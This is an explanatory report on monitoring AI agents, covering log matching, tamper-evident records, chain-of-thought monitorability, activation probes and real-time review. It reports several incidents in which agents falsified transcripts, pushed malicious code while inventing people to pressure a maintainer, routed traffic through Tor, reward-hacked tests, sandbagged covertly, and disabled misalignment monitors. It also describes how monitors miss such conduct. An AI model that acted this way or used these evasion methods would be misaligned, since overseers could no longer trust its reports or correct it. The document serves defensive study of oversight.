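Cloud services, databases and code-hosting sites keep logs of who used them. A typical entry lists the account or access key used, the resource requested, and whether the system allowed access. The logs therefore directly record refused requests, which are very useful for working out an agent's task. Security teams have long used these logs, and many services produce them automatically.

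Their weakness is that they identify accounts, which don't always correspond to agents. If the programmer at the ticket company lets an agent work under her own login, the database log will record everything it does under her name. An agent may also get in without logging in, as OpenAI's model did at the Medicare portal, and then it won't appear in a list of logins.

### Matching purpose to effects

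*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the central difficulty a "semantic gap". Transcripts and traces record an agent's apparent purpose, but a single shell command can have effects that appear only in system and network logs, which don't record purpose. An investigator needs both kinds of record and has to work out which request caused each effect.

A transcript shows only an agent's apparent purpose, because the reasons the agent states can be bad ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that in simulations Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid justifications for concluding that its human targets weren't real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

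In this invented example, the ticket company asks an agent to install a library that draws seat maps, run the tests and report back. The agent may download software from a public registry but may not send company data anywhere. Here are its transcript and the machine's network log for the same two minutes.

| Time | Transcript | Network log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Agent requests installation of the seat-map library | – |
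| 10:02:06 | – | Connection to the software registry, 2.1 MB received |
| 10:02:29 | – | Connection to an unfamiliar address, 38 kB sent |
| 10:02:31 | Result: one package installed | – |
| 10:03:10 | Agent requests a run of the tests | – |
| 10:03:52 | Result: all 41 tests passed | – |
| 10:04:05 | Closing message: the library works and all tests pass | – |

The request at 10:02:05 explains the download a second later. Nothing in the transcript explains the connection at 10:02:29, in which something sent out about twenty pages' worth of plain text. The tests involved no outside connection, as expected, and the closing message is accurate. Someone who read only the transcript would see a routine job, while the network log alone would show an unexplained upload but not what the machine was doing at the time.

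The upload happened between the request to install the library and the result, so the installation probably caused it, though another program on the same machine might have. The process log can show which program was responsible. Suppose it shows that the installer ran a setup script that came with the library, and that this script opened the connection. The agent never asked for the script by name, and the script's output didn't mention an upload, so the agent may not have known about it.

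The company should use the file log to interpret the discrepancy. If the script read only technical details of the machine, it was probably collecting usage statistics for the library's makers. If it opened the customer list just before connecting, the library is probably malicious and the agent was its victim. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the upload is evidence about the agent's own task. The discrepancy alone fits all three explanations, so the company should investigate before concluding that the agent did something wrong.

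An agent can also report an action that the logs don't show. If the agent had claimed in its closing message that it copied the test results to the company's online storage, the absence of any logged connection to that storage would show that the claim was false or that the copy had failed.

Zheng and colleagues built a program, AgentSight, that does this matching automatically. It captures the text passing between the agent and its model, and uses eBPF to record what the agent's processes do. It then links the two by the family tree of processes, by time (an event within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response may belong to it), and by content, such as a file name that appears in both the response and a system call. In the seat-map example, the family tree would connect the upload to the installation. Matching by content would fail because the unfamiliar address appears nowhere in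 the transcript, but that failure is also informative. A second AI model then reads the combined record and judges whether the events fit the agent's stated goal.

In one test, the researchers told an agent to download and build software whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them, sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server with a command that looked like part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its goal. Recording slowed the agent's work by an average of 2.9 per cent over three programming tasks.

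This shows that one machine can do the matching with little slowdown, but not how well the matching detects trouble. The paper includes only one attack of this kind and reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The slowdown figure comes from three repetitions of each task on a single server, and it doesn't show what it would cost to have an AI model read the combined record of every session.

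### What makes a record trustworthy

This matching assumes that the records are genuine, but some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face incident were not. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the program scoring their work would check how they had reached their answers. METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but each passage would have misled a reader about what the agent had done.

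A record is therefore safest if a program outside the agent's reach writes it. The software that records tool calls or collects telemetry should run on a different computer from the agent's commands, or at least under an account that those commands can't control. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries at which they record "tamper-proof", but that is too strong, because an agent that gained full control of the machine could interfere with anything running on it. Sending each entry to another computer as soon as it is written limits the damage, because an agent that takes over the machine later can't reach the entries already sent.

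The storage should also be append-only, so that programs can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. To make tampering detectable, the software can attach a short code to each entry, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an entry, recalculating the codes will give different results from that entry onward. Someone who could rewrite the whole file could also replace all the codes, so the company has to keep a copy of a recent code somewhere else for comparison. The codes can reveal changes made after an entry was written, but not whether the entry was false to begin with.

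Entries also need accurate timestamps from synchronized clocks. If the network log's clock in the seat-map example had been one minute fast, the upload would have appeared at 10:03:29, during the tests, and an investigator would have searched the wrong program first. METR had to reconstruct the timestamps for its analysis of the Hugging Face attack and warns that they may contain small errors. It also found that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from its data.

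Finally, each log entry should identify one agent and the person or organisation it acts for. Honeycomb, which sells software for reading traces, advises giving every subagent its own name and having the agent that starts it record the handover. Steps without a name appear under "Unknown". These names help a company follow its own agents, but they are only labels that software attaches. A separate access key for each agent, linked to the person who authorised the job, is stronger evidence because the systems the agent visits will record the key independently. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, sees the emerging legal questions as less about whether autonomous agents can affect other people's systems than about how organisations will establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence when they do.

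### The AI Security Institute's incident

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an account of an incident in which network records and transcripts each showed part of what had happened. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in about one in five of its 43 runs.

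In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no harm from the attempt. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

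Ordinary security monitoring only partly explains how the agents were caught. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that people use to disguise where their traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines concerned. NeuralTrust, a security company, calls the detection and response fast.

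But the activity had begun on 25 July, and the agent had submitted its malicious code before the alert. AISI credits "general monitoring after the fact", and acknowledges that monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. A human reviewer, not a security tool, kept the malicious code out of the project.

The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the Tor traffic looked strange because the agents had legitimate internet access and no obvious need for Tor. The agent used it to get around restrictions at GitHub, the site that hosts the project. If the agent had connected to GitHub directly, its traffic would have looked much like the traffic AISI had allowed.

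AISI began investigating because of the network log and learned from the transcripts what the agent had been doing. Staff reviewed all the runs using automated scanning and expert reading. AISI mentions an alert for only one machine, so staff apparently found the misconduct in the other nine runs through this review. NeuralTrust estimates that the material contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run.

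GitHub's public pages would have been a poor substitute for those transcripts. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity on the site to make it look harmless. An agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them, so the activity under one account name could come from several agents.

If no alert goes off, misconduct can go unnoticed in the records for months. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April 2026. Anthropic discovered the breaches only after the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review 141,006 past evaluation runs. AISI has also been searching its archive, and had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts when iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026)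 was published. It is also building monitoring that can block an agent's out-of-scope actions as they happen.

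## The agent's reasoning and internal activity as evidence of purpose

If one agent copies a customer database to make a backup and another copies it to send it elsewhere, the two may leave the same logs but have very different chains of thought. A model often uses its reasoning to plan several steps ahead, so the destination of the copy can appear in its chain of thought long before any data leaves the machine. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can then raise an alert before the upload starts.

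Such a sentence is one more observation in the formula for inferring a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of agents copying a database intend to send it out. Of these, 30 per cent say so in their reasoning, and 0.1 per cent of the others write something that reads the same way. Seeing such a sentence raises the probability that the agent intends to send the data out from 1 to about 75 per cent. Not seeing one lowers it only to about 0.7 per cent. Incriminating reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a bad purpose, but its absence is only weak evidence against one when many agents with a bad purpose never write it down.

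### Why the text can be incomplete or wrong

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes all the text so far through its layers of calculation. One pass can do only a limited amount of work, so on a long problem the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in later passes. An agent's reasoning on a difficult job therefore tends to contain its plan. But the reasoning need not include anything the model can work out without writing it down. For example, an agent could change 19.99 to 19.00 in a test without explaining why, because that decision takes very little working out.

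The reasoning a model writes may also misstate why it acted. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect informative reasoning. Reinforcement learning doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the model has no incentive to leave things out. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. But neither reason ensures that the model's explanation is accurate. If a model favours an answer because its user hinted at it, a plausible argument for that answer earns the same reward as admitting the hint's influence.

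### What happens when a developer penalises suspect reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) described how the company used one AI model to read the reasoning of another that was learning to write software. In each task, the second model received a partly written program and an instruction to make all the tests pass, much like the refund repair on a larger scale. OpenAI wanted to catch reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, such as by disabling a test.

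The monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI adapted with a simple prompt. It read the coding model's reasoning, actions and final output. The coding model often wrote explicitly what it was doing, with remarks such as "Let's hack". Twice during training it found a trick that worked in nearly every environment, and each time staff noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed it. OpenAI also ran a monitor that read only the actions. It missed many of the hacks that the monitor with access to the reasoning caught, and it caught almost none that the other missed.

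The researchers then tried to prevent cheating by lowering the model's reward, in a new training run, whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the unpenalised model wrote that it would skip all the tests, and then did so. The penalised model reasoned through several ordinary explanations for a bug, then edited a test so that it no longer checked anything.

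The penalty depends on what the monitor detects in the text, so it can't discourage cheating that the text doesn't mention. Once it is in place, a model that used to announce its cheating can raise its score by solving the task honestly or by cheating without the announcement. Honest work scores well on tasks the model can solve. On tasks it can't solve, an honest attempt scores low, while unannounced cheating gets the full reward. The model doesn't have to decide to conceal anything for this cheating to be reinforced, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever preceded a high score.

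OpenAI deliberately let the monitor in this experiment read only the model's reasoning, and says the edited test got through only because of that restriction. A monitor that also saw the model's actions could have caught it. The experiment therefore shows how a developer can destroy the value of reasoning as evidence, but it doesn't show that a penalised model can evade every kind of monitor.

OpenAI recommends that developers put no strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It urges "extreme caution" with even light pressure, because it is hard to tell in practice when a model begins to hide its intent. If users need to see reasoning that complies with a content policy, a separate model can summarise or clean it up. Developers can still act on the monitor's alerts by stopping a session or repairing a faulty task, as OpenAI's staff did with the two tricks.

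This advice has become harder to follow. According to the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that models' reasoning increasingly mixes with their messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate out the reasoning that they want to leave alone. The post also says that Anthropic has accidentally trained on its models' reasoning.

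### How researchers define and measure monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict "properties of interest" of an agent's behavior, such as whether it doctored a test or, more harmlessly, whether it used a particular hint. Monitorability in this sense increases when the agent is clearer or the monitor is more capable, and it also depends on whether the monitor can see the agent's reasoning, its actions or both. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) instead uses the word for something intrinsic to the agent's model that doesn't depend on the monitor's skill. However, its scores come from a particular monitor, so a different monitor could change them.

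OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* sets out a framework of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. The evaluations fall into three groups according to how the testers know the right answer.

In an *intervention* test, testers run the same question with and without a controlled change, such as an added hint. If the change affects the model's answers, the monitor should find evidence of its influence in the reasoning. A *process* test uses problems with only a few valid routes to the solution. Experts list the routes beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used a process test made up of physics questions with annotated, theorem-based solutions. An *outcome-property* test concerns a property of the result that testers can check, such as whether a program cheats its tests. In another test of this type, testers remove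 the image of a chart and ask the model questions about it, and the monitor has to predict a property of the answer from the reasoning.

The main score combines two rates:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of this product. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs that contain cheating and 10 of 100 that don't, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25 on average. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because if only 5 per cent of runs contained cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 95 per cent of the time.

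Intervention tests need a correction, because a model that received a hint might have given the same answer without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out a version from another set of tests, MonitorBench:

score = min(F ÷ R, 1)

F is the share of successful runs with the hint in which the monitor reports the hint's influence. R is the smallest share of those successes that the hint could have caused. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs without a hint and 80 of 100 with it, about 40 of the 80 successes might have happened anyway. The hint therefore caused at least the other 40, and R is 0.5. A monitor that reports the hint's influence in 32 of the 80 has an F of 0.4 and scores 0.8.

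*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that nobody can generally identify which individual successes the hint caused, since each run happens either with the hint or without it. A monitor that flagged exactly the wrong 40 runs in this example would get a perfect score. The measure is useful for comparing models over many runs, but a high score doesn't show that the monitor is right about any given session.

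### What OpenAI's tests found in 2025

Most of the frontier reasoning models that OpenAI tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. In nearly every setting, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning did much better than one that could see only its actions and outputs. One clear exception was a test of sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user), where monitorability was very low. A model can easily leave this influence out of its reasoning, since agreeing with someone takes little working out.

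Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons at length can come close to the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the pattern. It also followed two large reinforcement-learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability in either, but warned that much larger runs might behave differently.

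OpenAI had several models monitor GPT-5 Thinking and varied how long each of them reasoned. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. In a comparison using a different agent, o4-mini, longer reasoning improved the monitor's performance faster when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. A model weaker than the agent it monitors can therefore make up some of the difference by using more computation, as long as the agent's reasoning contains relevant evidence.

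A monitor can also get more evidence from follow-up questions. The researchers kept a model's original question, reasoning and answer and added a follow-up, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model reasoned again before replying, and the monitor read the new reasoning too. This helped most when the model had originally reasoned very little, and repeating the question helped further. The benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply. OpenAI takes this to mean that models are not forthcoming with the user but reveal more in their reasoning. The results, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that an operator who has doubts about an agent could pause and question it, using extra computation only in those cases.

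Each of OpenAI's tests covers a single aspect of reasoning, and a model may recognise the artificial ones as tests. In January 2026 METR published preliminary results, based on a small set of tasks, from a setting closer to an agent's ordinary work. An agent did a software task while also trying to complete a small, unrelated task without attracting attention. The monitor was told only about the software task. Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. Access to the agent's reasoning helped considerably with one model but only a little with another, whose reasoning METR had received in summarised form. Monitors sometimes noticed an odd action but dismissed it as harmless.

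### GPT-6 Astra and later models

Monitoring a model's chain of thought is safer if the model has little control over its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found this limitation in the frontier models of the time and describes it as reassuring. The tests measure *controllability* by asking a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this when asked is probably also bad at keeping an incriminating plan out of its chain of thought.

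OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details, separating ordinary conditions from adversarial ones, in which testers encourage the model to evade a monitor.

Under ordinary conditions, most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that often left out what the monitor needed. Sometimes there was little or no reasoning. When OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length from the two models, much of the gap closed in several tests. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a health question came with the patient's own opinion. In both, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that appeared unrelated to that information.

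Astra's actions and answers, however, were more revealing than Sol's. In two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. In another test it scored better only because it was worse at hiding confidential data it had smuggled out. These gains didn't make up for the loss. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", where full context means that the monitor sees the reasoning as well as the actions.

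The differences were larger in the tests of what Astra can do when told to. The card also includes results from AISI.

| What the testers measured | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reasoning passages of 750–1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about their form or content | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Share of samples that followed such an instruction in a separate test | AISI | 48% | 93% |
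| Human working time of maths problems that the model solves half the time with no written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of deliberately wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after testers told the model to evade it | OpenAI | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The last row comes from a test of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly to appear less capable. When told to sandbag, both models lowered their scores on questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, but only Astra could hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. Wrong answers look similar whether or not they are deliberate, so the model's actions are little help in detecting sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

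The results differed when OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, which requires visible actions. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about this monitor, without asking it to evade anything, the monitor caught a substantially smaller share. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack. Telling Astra about the monitor made no comparable difference in the sandbagging test.

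OpenAI also looked for hidden reasoning, useful calculation disguised as innocent text. It gave the models maths problems that they couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning, and told them to work on these secretly during a programming job. Neither model solved the problems without the monitor noticing. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs little or no written reasoning.

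*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that inference. An agent that knows its reasoning is being read could still use it to plan the theft of a database, writing freely about file sizes and connection speeds and omitting only where the data will end up. This is a good objection, because much of the reasoning behind a real theft would look like ordinary technical work. In OpenAI's test, the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, so any written step of the secret task could give it away.

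OpenAI qualifies its warning by noting that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the loss under ordinary conditions occurred without such instructions. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors successfully, and it cautions that its maths figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often unavailable through the interface AISI used, with up to 80 per cent missing on long simulated cyberattacks, which seriously handicaps an outside monitor that depends on them.

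The cause of the decline is unsettled. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes it to a jump in intelligence, and rules out both direct training pressure on the reasoning and a change in the model's architecture. He also reports that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater ability probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the drop is larger than past trends would predict. Astra makes limited use of recurrent depth, in which a model processes the same text several times before producing the next token. This lets it do more computation without writing anything down, although Pachocki says the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

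Controllability is also an imperfect guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two on six of OpenAI's tests and found that the relationship depends on what the model has to control and on which test measures monitorability. Astra's rise in controllability is therefore a warning sign, but direct tests of monitorability are stronger evidence.

Other developers have begun to use the published tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares a newer model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size that exposes its full reasoning. For each question in the intervention tests, the testers collected 30 responses with the change and 30 without it. They used separate responses to select questions and to calculate scores, which avoids favouring questions where the change seemed to matter only by chance. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests and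 on one test of gaming a task. The report does not compare Beam with Astra, so its results provide little evidence about whether monitorability is declining across the industry.

### How an activation probe works

A monitor that can't rely on what a model writes may be able to use the model's internal activity instead. When OpenAI released Astra, it listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating. OpenAI's monitoring system now begins with activation probes.

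While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. These numbers are called activations, and there might be several thousand in each vector. To build a probe, researchers collect labeled examples, such as code that cheats a test and code that solves the problem. They run the examples through the model, save the vectors, and look for a set of weights, one for each position in the vector, that separates the two groups. A simple way to find the weights is to average the vectors in each group and subtract one average from the other.

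With the weights fixed, the probe calculates a score for any new vector *h*:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

In an invented example with three-number vectors, the average vector for cheating is (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the average for honest work is (0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives the weights (1.5, 0, −0.5). The middle number has no effect on the score because its average is the same in both groups. The average cheating example scores 2.5 and the average honest one scores 0, so a threshold of 1.25 lies halfway between them. A new passage with the vector (1.8, 0.9, 1.0) scores 2.2, so the probe flags it.

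The developer sets the threshold by running the probe on many harmless sessions and deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless work. The developer also has to combine the token scores in a session, for instance by averaging over each step, so that a single high-scoring token doesn't trigger an alert.

Probes take little extra compute because the model has already calculated its activations to write the text. A probe adds one multiplication per activation, whereas an AI monitor has to read the whole transcript again. But using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which the developer and anyone running a model with published weights have, but a customer who uses the agent over the internet does not.

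### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published on 17 September 2026, applies this method to agents. Goodfire is an interpretability company and one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. It sells Silico, software for work on language models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that internal monitoring works.

The researchers subtracted averages, as in the example above, using activations from simple, artificial code examples, and found a direction in the model's activations that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that produced the strongest signal. One described computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an AI system that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding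 information in the maps. Neither passage involves cheating on a programming test, which suggests that the signal corresponds to something broader than the examples it came from.

The team also measured how often three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, engaged in reward hacking on three widely used agent benchmarks. They found it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The category is broad, and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory when the instructions were to solve the problem independently. Reciting a known answer breaks the benchmark's rules but is much milder than breaking into a server, so the figures don't show how often agents do serious harm.

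Goodfire reports that its probes detect reward hacking quite effectively, catch cases missed by AI monitors that read the chain of thought, and generalise well beyond the examples used to build them. The second claim matters most to an operator, because a probe that only repeated a text monitor's findings would save money without adding evidence. It also most needs to be tested at equal false-alarm rates, since any detector will catch more cases if it is allowed more false alarms. Independent tests on ordinary work, where cheating is much rarer than in these benchmarks, would better show how useful the probes are.

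The probe shows that the model's internal state differs consistently when reward hacking occurs. An operator can use that difference without deciding whether it amounts to knowledge, so the method does not require the title's claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking.

Goodfire suggests using alerts to pause a run, or to find faulty environments and impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Neither use alters the model's activations. Lowering a model's reward whenever the probe raised an alert, however, might recreate the problem that OpenAI found with reasoning text. Training could favour cheating that produces a different internal pattern, which the probe would miss.

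### Known and unknown kinds of misconduct

A probe responds to whatever separated its labelled examples. If the cheating examples were all shorter than the honest ones, the probe might detect short passages. If the examples vary enough, the most consistent difference may be something general, such as the idea of gaming a measure, and the probe can then respond to tricks that were not in the examples. Goodfire's results are evidence of such transfer, from artificial code to the work of real agents.

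The two internet passages only describe cheating, so a reward-hacking probe might also raise an alert when an agent is honestly writing software to detect cheats. The probe may also miss failures that don't involve gaming a measure. The agent that restored invoices and forgot to delete a decrypted file may have just been careless, in which case there is no reason to expect the signal. An alert is a good reason to look at a session, but the absence of one is almost no evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

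Researchers can estimate how far a probe generalises by leaving out one kind of misconduct when they build it and then testing it on that kind. For example, they could build a probe from cases of doctored tests and stolen answer keys, then test it on agents that evade a network restriction. Success would make it more plausible that the probe can catch new kinds of misconduct, but would not prove it, because the researchers already knew about the kind they left out.

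### When the agent sees nothing wrong

Both methods work least well when an agent sincerely believes that a forbidden step is part of its job. In the refund repair, the programmer told the agent not to change the payment settings. Suppose the agent traces the missing cents to a rounding option in those settings. It writes that the option is the root cause and that it will now correct it to complete the repair. It has not realized that the programmer's earlier instruction applies to this option.

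A text monitor that looks for signs of deceit will find none here, because the agent describes its plan accurately and believes it is doing what the programmer asked. A monitor that compares each planned step with the programmer's instruction has a much easier task, because the agent has said it will edit the payment settings. The reasoning is excellent evidence in this case, and it is available before the edit.

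That depends on the agent describing the step in recognisable terms. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks that they could not complete without breaking a rule. Sol tended to say explicitly that it was getting round the rule, while Astra often presented its workaround as ordinary code reorganisation. When OpenAI compared short passages of equal length, the monitor did worse on Astra, partly because of this wording. OpenAI says the wording is not necessarily deliberate and is consistent with more motivated reasoning, in which a model finds an acceptable description for something it is already inclined to do. If the agent in the refund repair wrote only that it was "correcting the refund configuration", a monitor could easily let the edit pass.

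A reward-hacking probe will probably miss the edit as well. It detects an internal pattern associated with cheating, which may be absent in an agent that sincerely believes the change is a repair. The probe might do better on Astra's relabelled workarounds, if the model's internal state still resembles cheating even though its words do not. A probe built from examples of agents breaking explicit instructions would suit the refund case better, but it could work only if the conflict with the instruction leaves a trace in the activations, which it may not do if the agent has lost track of the limit.

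The file log would show the edit to the payment settings regardless of what the agent believed. A simple rule could block the edit, and the agent's reasoning would then help the programmer decide what had gone wrong. If the agent overlooked the limit, repeating the instruction may be enough. If it remembered the limit but justified breaking it, she has reason to check its other work. She should not treat the edit as allowed just because the argument for it is good. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra had instructions to hide what it was doing. It rerouted requests to an unmonitored system and presented the change as a permitted test. The monitor could see both its reasoning and its actions but did not flag the change.

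## Monitoring in real time

A log entry showing that an agent has edited the payment settings is most useful if a programmer reads it before the change affects any refunds. If she reads it a week later, she can restore the settings and correct the payments, but some customers will already have received the wrong amount.

How fast monitoring has to be therefore depends on the harm that the company wants to prevent. After the first recorded sign of trouble, a monitor has to notice it (detection), a person or program has to decide whether the alert is genuine and how serious it is (triage), and a person or program has to stop the agent or limit the damage (response). Monitoring works in real time if

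detection time + triage time + response time < time until the harm

Monitoring counts as real time if it lets someone respond before the harm happens. A monitor that takes twenty minutes can meet this test if the harm takes a day. The time people take to look at an alert also counts, so an alert that goes off within a second fails if the harm happens on Saturday and nobody looks at it until Monday.

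Two invented cases at the ticket company show how much the time available to stop an agent can vary. In the first, an agent preparing a sales report emails the customer list to an outside address. This takes one tool call and less than a second, and nobody can take the email back. In the second, an agent meets a network restriction and tries different ways around it for an hour until one works. OpenAI's long-running model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox.

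### Blocking, near-real-time and after-the-fact review

In blocking monitoring, the program that runs the agent's loop holds each tool call until a check approves it. Only this kind of monitoring can stop the email, because the check happens before the email is sent. However, the checks slow the agent down. If an agent makes 400 tool calls and an AI reviewer takes five seconds over each, the job takes 33 minutes longer. If the company uses the reviewer only for irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and the job contains six of them, the delay is 30 seconds. A simple rule, such as one that refuses attachments to outside addresses, takes a few milliseconds, so it can check every call.

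A blocking check also has to allow or stop an action before the agent's next steps are visible. In the second case, each attempt to get around the restriction might look like ordinary troubleshooting, and a reviewer that stopped all troubleshooting would make the agent useless.

OpenAI requires a blocking reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company already expected Auto-Review to stop attempts to get around security measures. In October 2026 it specifically instructed Auto-Review to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring, after agents had done this during ordinary engineering work.

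In near-real-time monitoring, a monitor reads what the agent has just done while the agent keeps working. This doesn't slow the agent down, and the monitor can judge several steps together. But the agent can do damage before anyone reacts, so this kind of monitoring can't stop the email. It can stop the hour-long search only if the monitor checks often enough. Suppose reading the latest steps takes two minutes, and a person then needs 15 minutes to see the alert and pause the agent. If the monitor checks every 10 minutes, the company stops the agent at most 27 minutes after the first suspicious attempt. If it checks every 45 minutes, stopping the agent may take 62 minutes, by which time the agent is out.

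After-the-fact monitoring examines sessions that have ended. It can use the whole record, including the outcome, and the company can repeat it when a better monitor becomes available. It's also the easiest to schedule, since no action is on hold until it finishes. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can limit further harm. In the email case, the company could ask the recipient to delete the list, warn its customers, and prevent other agents from sending such attachments.

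Monitoring can also guide decisions that take days or weeks. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour from one stage of reinforcement learning to the next, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue or change a training run. An increase over several days is useful evidence for that decision, even if nobody could have stopped the individual sessions.

### Why the cheap checks come first

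Having a capable AI model read every step of every agent can cost a large fraction of what the agents cost to run, so companies tend to arrange their monitors in layers. A cheap monitor checks everything and passes a small share to a more expensive one, which passes on an even smaller share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents produce a million short stretches of activity a day, and that an AI review of one stretch costs 1,000 times as much as running an activation probe on it. The company runs the probe on every stretch. The AI then reviews the 2 per cent that the probe flags (20,000 stretches) and a random 5 per cent of the rest (49,000). Running the probe costs as much as another 1,000 reviews, so the total is equivalent to 70,000 reviews, or 7 per cent of the cost of reviewing everything. Most of that is spent on the random sample.

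The layers that make this saving can also miss concerning cases, because a case has to get through every layer before a person hears of it. If each of three layers passes on 90 per cent of the truly concerning cases it receives, only 73 per cent reach the end (0.9³). A company should therefore set the first layer to flag too many cases rather than too few, since later layers can dismiss a false alarm but can't recover a case that never reached them.

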